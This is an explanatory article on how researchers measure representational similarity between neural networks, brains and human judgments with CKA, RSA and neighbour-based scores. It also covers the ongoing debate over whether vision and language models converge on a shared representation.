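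With a true distance, each brain region or network can be represented as a point in an ordinary space. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances stayed within roughly 5% of their original values for the brain regions and 10% for the networks. Williams and colleagues could then use the coordinates in standard statistical methods. Anatomically related regions lay close together, and the coordinates predicted a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy. For the artificial networks, the coordinates predicted accuracy moderately well, even when they came from the first layer, which had the same design in every network. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) extended the approach by treating the successive layers of a network as steps along a path.

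Even with a better distance measure, what similarity means remains an open question. Williams and colleagues warned that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network carries out.

### Recordings of few neurons

Even debiased CKA comes out too low when electrodes record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues derived the approximate size of the error:

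average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two full populations vary. In their example, two perfectly aligned populations with 300 dimensions each score only 0.4 when 200 neurons are recorded from each, and reaching 0.9 would take about 2,700 per population. The error multiplies the true score, so it vanishes when that score is 0, which is why Murphy and colleagues' test with unrelated random tables could not reveal it.

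Chun and colleagues tested their corrected estimator on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 20,000 photographs of objects. The electrodes, 1,046 in one monkey and 960 in the other, covered three areas of the visual cortex: V1, an early area that responds to simple visual patterns, and V4 and IT, later areas that are sensitive to meaning. The researchers first split the electrodes in one area of one monkey into two sets. The true CKA between two such sets is 1 on average. The older estimators gave values well below 1 that depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new one came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

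Corrected CKA between the two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, which gives a reference point for judging artificial networks. Chun and colleagues compared the recordings with two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. As earlier studies had found, V1 was most similar to early layers and IT to late ones. The networks scored lower for IT, but the similarity between the monkeys was also lower there by a similar factor, so relative to the other monkey the networks did about equally well in all three areas. Raw scores alone would have made the networks look like poor models of IT. With only two animals and two networks, this is a warning about raw scores rather than a general result.

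The correction also reversed one conclusion about the brain. CKA can compare an area's responses to two categories of objects, and a low score suggests that the area represents the categories differently. The debiased scores were low in V1, which suggested that this early visual area already distinguished kinds of objects, but the corrected scores were close to 1.

### Which network is most brain-like?

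CKA is one of several measures in use, and in some areas it is not the main one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers used an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's activations through a linear map and scores the prediction. Several others used RSA.

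The choice of measure can change which network looks most like a brain. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared recurrent networks with recordings from monkeys. Which networks were closest to the recordings depended on the measure, as did whether the networks were closer than altered copies of the recordings. The researchers also adjusted artificial data to raise each score directly, and found that what counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the dataset.

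Ansh Soni and colleagues made the same point about networks and brains in a 2024 preprint. They changed its title in a July 2026 revision but kept the conclusion that such findings "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure". Studies even disagree about whether more capable vision models are more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* contrasts two findings. On Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, similarity to the brain rises with classification accuracy and then levels off. A study with RSA found that more complex models were less similar to human brain activity. The studies also used different brain data, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole conflict. Averaging scores doesn't remove the problem, since *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found that the way a benchmark combines its scores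 can also influence the conclusions.

One response is to combine measures that test different things, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends. The paper puts CKA and RSA in the same group because both compare tables of similarities between stimuli. Williams's equivalence supports that grouping. Reporting RSA alongside CKA therefore adds little independent evidence, and a linear prediction or a neuron-by-neuron match would add more. Another response is to judge measures by whether they give lower similarity scores to systems that behave differently. According to *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), it remains an open question which measures meet that standard.

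### Human judgments of similarity

Kornblith's work with Lukas Muttenthaler, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, compares networks with human behaviour instead of brain recordings. It uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra when shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but the choice is harder with a knife, a table and a candelabra.

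In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues gave the same task to a wide range of vision models and compared the models' choices with 1.46 million human responses to photographs of 1,854 objects. For each set of three images, they found the pair with the most similar representations in the model and counted the remaining image as the model's choice. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, no model could match more than about 67% of the choices.

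The correlation between a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and its agreement with people was only 0.099. Agreement depended on the training objective, even among models with the same architecture, and on the training data. Architecture and number of parameters made almost no difference. Models trained on images with captions, or on a very large and varied image collection, generally agreed better with people, most clearly after a linear transformation fitted to human choices. Training on EcoSet, an image collection designed to reflect what people encounter, gave worse agreement than training on ImageNet. The researchers also found support for the main findings in two smaller datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity, though they used RSA rather than CKA for these.

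The linear transformation raised agreement considerably, even on images left out of the fitting. The best models then reached 60% to 61.5%. These models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data alone would not close the remaining gap. They considered only linear transformations, and a nonlinear one might raise agreement further.

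### Training networks on human judgments

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested whether closer agreement with people makes a network more useful. They found that it depends on how the network's representations are changed. Their "naive" transform only maximised agreement with human choices, while their "gLocal" transform also aimed to preserve each image's similarities to its near neighbours. The table gives the results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The last two rows are averages over several datasets.

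| Test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Detection of anomalous images | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The naive transform increased agreement with human judgments but lowered classification accuracy by 20 percentage points. It had disrupted the fine detail of the representation, so only 12.2% of images kept their nearest neighbour, compared with 76.3% under gLocal. People's choices among randomly selected objects mostly reflect broad categories, so they contain little information about how to arrange similar objects.

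Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this explanation with linear CKA, which was useful because it emphasises the largest principal components, and these carry the broad arrangement of the images. The gLocal representation was closer to the naive one than to the original, but when the researchers removed the ten largest components, it was closer to the original. So the transform had changed the broad arrangement and kept most of the detail. It did little to improve models trained only on ImageNet, perhaps because they lack the concepts people use to organise objects.

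Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*, moved from transforming a finished representation to retraining the network. Collecting enough human judgments for that would be expensive, so they used a model to imitate them:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to a "teacher" model so that it reproduced human odd-one-out choices and people's uncertainty about them. The teacher matched 61.7% of choices.
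2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible choice.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the results, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected new judgments at several levels of abstraction from 473 people (the number in their 2024 preprint). The table shows the range of agreement across models.

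| Kind of judgment | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models improved most on broad categories, where they had been weakest. One original model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and retraining moved the lizards towards other animals. Some models exceeded the human figure because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, and individual people often disagree with the majority. After retraining, the models also tended to be more uncertain on questions that people took longer to answer.

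The retrained models were often better at other tasks. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. These results are good evidence that the broad arrangement of human concepts helps a vision model generalise, though it didn't help in the other eight combinations.

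Kornblith is the last-listed author of the 2022 and 2023 papers but had a smaller role in the *Nature* paper, which appeared after Kornblith moved to Anthropic. According to the preprint's statement of contributions, Muttenthaler initiated and led the project, while Kornblith contributed to methodology, validation, supervision and editing. Both also co-wrote *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), led by Ilia Sucholutsky. Its 33 authors include Kriegeskorte, so the paper brought together researchers who developed RSA and CKA.

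### Representations and goals

In these papers, "alignment" means agreement between representations, whereas in AI safety it usually refers to whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest in the *Nature* paper that their method may contribute to the broader problem of building human-aligned AI, but their experiments measured how vision models group and classify images, not what any system would try to achieve. A system could group photographs exactly as people do and still use that knowledge for purposes people would reject. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments are flawed and vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement may not be desirable even for representations.

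*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that brain-like representations could matter for ontology identification, which means finding the parts of an AI system's internal model that correspond to human concepts. Those concepts might be easier to find in a system that already organises the world as people do. The review reached no strong conclusion, partly because researchers disagree so much about how to measure similarity.

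## Do different networks converge on the same representation?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar problems learn similar features or representations. Networks could share features. For example, a direction in one network's activations that responds to dates could have a counterpart in another network. They could also share geometry, so that inputs close together in one network are also close together in another, even if no single feature matches. CKA measures shared geometry. The leading claim that networks converge builds on Kornblith's work, as do several tests of that claim.

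### Shared features in language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for both kinds of similarity. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two language models, then compared the features in three steps:

1. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly.
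2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner.
3. They measured whether the remaining features had the same arrangement in both models, using SVCCA and RSA. Each row of their tables was the direction of a feature, not an input.

For two middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features, and RSA gave 0.195, against nearly zero. Both scores are well above chance, but they describe only a selected part of each model, because typically only about 20% of the pairs survived the second step. The filtering itself also raised the scores. The lower RSA score suggests that the distances between features agree less well than the spaces the features span.

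In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of features for four small language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared features explained 96.6% as much variance as features trained separately for each model. Because the training rewards features that work for all four models, Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared set is possible for these models, not that models in general converge.

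### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim about shared geometry in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks trained with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover the world that cast them.

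Following the 2019 CKA paper, Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its similarity matrix, which lets them compare a vision model with a language model. They also cite the paper's finding that wider networks resemble one another more as early evidence that agreement grows with scale. That finding concerned copies of one architecture trained on the same images, so it is much narrower than their hypothesis.

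Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, meaning it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied. However, the models differed in more than ability. Sixty were residual networks trained to match related views of an image, many on synthetic pictures.

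The second experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model gives a similarity matrix for the images, and a language model gives one for the captions. Row i of both matrices refers to the same image-caption pair, so the matrices can be compared. They agreed more when either model was better.

In both experiments, Huh and colleagues measured agreement with mutual k-nearest neighbours instead of CKA:

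score = average over inputs of (neighbours that appear in both lists of k) / k

They set k to 10. Their first attempts with CKA had shown only "a very weak trend of alignment", even among models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, and it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. Comparing only near neighbours is reasonable, but it limits what can be concluded from the results, since an input can have the same neighbours in two networks but at different distances.

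The agreement score between images and text was also low in absolute terms, reaching 0.16. On average, an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, whereas unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve only a few. Larger models can get closer to the best solution, if there is one, whereas small models may fall short of it in different ways. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large models from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

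They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically:

1. A contrastive network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs.
2. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of its representations of observations a and b approaches, up to a constant, log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If a and b each have probability 0.05 and occur together with probability 0.01, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4.
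3. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one image and one caption. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarity matrix.

The assumption in the third step is unrealistic. Captions leave out most of what an image contains, and no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is Huh and colleagues' own example. They suggest that the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each model limit how far agreement can rise. In a preliminary test, longer captions brought language models closer to vision models.

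### Dependence on the dataset

If good models converge, models that perform equally well should have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues, including Kornblith, tested this on 64 vision models and 23 image datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), with linear CKA as their main measure.

They computed CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over. It carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, and worst when one model had learned from labelled images and the other from images with captions. Architecture and size mattered less than the training objective.

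Ciernik and colleagues then compared each pair's CKA with the difference between the two models' accuracies. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate models had similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, CKA was only weakly related to the accuracy difference, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Varied images may offer several cues, such as the background, so models can classify them correctly in different ways. They conclude that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds "depends on the nature of a dataset".

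This study did not compare images with text, and agreement could still grow with scale on average. But its results are a good reason not to generalise from one set of 1,000 photographs or 1,024 captioned images.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues questioned the scores. Larger models tend to be wider, which inflates ordinary CKA when there are few examples. Researchers also seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Larger models tend to have more layers, and taking the highest score from more comparisons inflates the result.

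The highest of many noisy scores is above average even when there is no real similarity. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the best of ten rolls averages 5.8. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
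3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold.

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. The correction has to come after the search for the best layers, because some of the inflation remained when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result.

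They applied the calibration procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual k-nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level of mutual k-nearest neighbours is about 0.01 regardless of the models' width, so calibration changes its scores little. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models represent the same inputs as neighbours but at different distances.

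Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They write that it "refines rather than refutes" the original. A correlation of 0.45 is some evidence that the whole geometry converges, but much weaker evidence than the uncorrected scores seemed to provide.

### Searching among millions of items

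In these comparisons of images and text, each item's neighbours came from a set of only 1,024 items. In such a small set, an image's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 1 million and then 15 million items. Their main comparison used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

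As the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when comparing each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), and from 0.058 to 0.001 when comparing only the nearest (k = 1). Agreement held steady when k was set to 1% of the items, but that is 150,000 neighbours in a set of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues argue that such agreement is coarse, because both models group items into the same broad categories but order them differently within a category. Given a picture of a car, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car.

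Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so not all pairs of models showed the drop. This control is the best evidence that the drop reflects a real difference between images and text.

Stronger language models also no longer agreed better with DINOv2 than weaker ones when the comparison used 1 million items and k = 10. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. Agreement levelled off among models that did well on reasoning and knowledge tests, but the earlier trend partly continued when they measured capability by a common-sense test or by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text.

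They also examined whether short captions explain the gap, as Huh and colleagues had suggested. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even with longer captions, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models when measured with RSA, and 83–92% when measured with CKA. The CKA figure is higher because the largest components carry the broad categories on which the models agree.

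Koepke and colleagues therefore doubt Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they consider the "local" agreement that survived calibration coarse too.

### Neighbours without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the same contrast for another reason. Mutual k-nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either property could explain why their results differ.

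To separate these properties, they used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items without loops and with the smallest possible total length of links. They measured the share of links that two trees have in common, which covers the whole set but ignores distances. After calibration, this share generally rose with capability, as neighbour agreement did. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968 across the 204 model pairs.

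You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. After putting the distances on a common scale, they multiplied each match by

exp(−|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.39 of a match. With this setting, neighbour agreement fell to 39.2% of its original value and tree agreement to 34.9%. Some drop is inevitable with such a formula. The more informative result is that agreement rose less and less with capability as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

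### Replies and remaining disagreements

In their October 2026 response, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues partly defend the original hypothesis. They show that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The calibration threshold depends on the layer with the highest chance score, and in some families of language models that score grows with model size at least as fast as the real score. In the first LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. Debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero, barely changed under calibration.

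They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Two of the four families had only three model sizes. In another family, a simpler normalisation of the activations reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour agreement at middle layers, so even the evidence that survived calibration depends on the choice of normalisation.

Shi and colleagues also reply to the other two critiques. Searching a larger set with k fixed makes the test finer, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. Yet their own measurements support the distinction between images and text. A tenfold larger set typically cut agreement between vision and language models to about 27% of its previous value, and agreement between vision models to about 62%. Agreement between copies of one language model with different starting weights stayed almost unchanged. About 88% of the links that the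 spanning trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour agreement at k = 1. There are more of the other shared links than chance would produce, but they show no established trend with size.

All these researchers accept that vision and language models agree more than they would by chance, but they disagree about which kind of agreement counts as convergence. Huh and colleagues describe an ideal case in which two networks match on every distance. Such networks would also match on every neighbour, but networks can share neighbours without matching on distances. Huh and colleagues take rising neighbour agreement as a sign of progress towards a full match. Koepke and colleagues require agreement on fine detail, and they find no evidence of it between images and text. Gröger and colleagues limit convergence to neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues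 extend it to relations across the whole set.

Researchers also disagree about what the representations would be converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on the endpoint. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure but reject the inference that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. It could also come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth, where all the data originate.

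Shared architecture may also make representations similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), CKA was 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that training made the models less alike and that much of their similarity comes from shared design. This is a good reason to include untrained networks in such comparisons, but shared architecture can't explain why a language model's agreement with a vision model would rise with capability.
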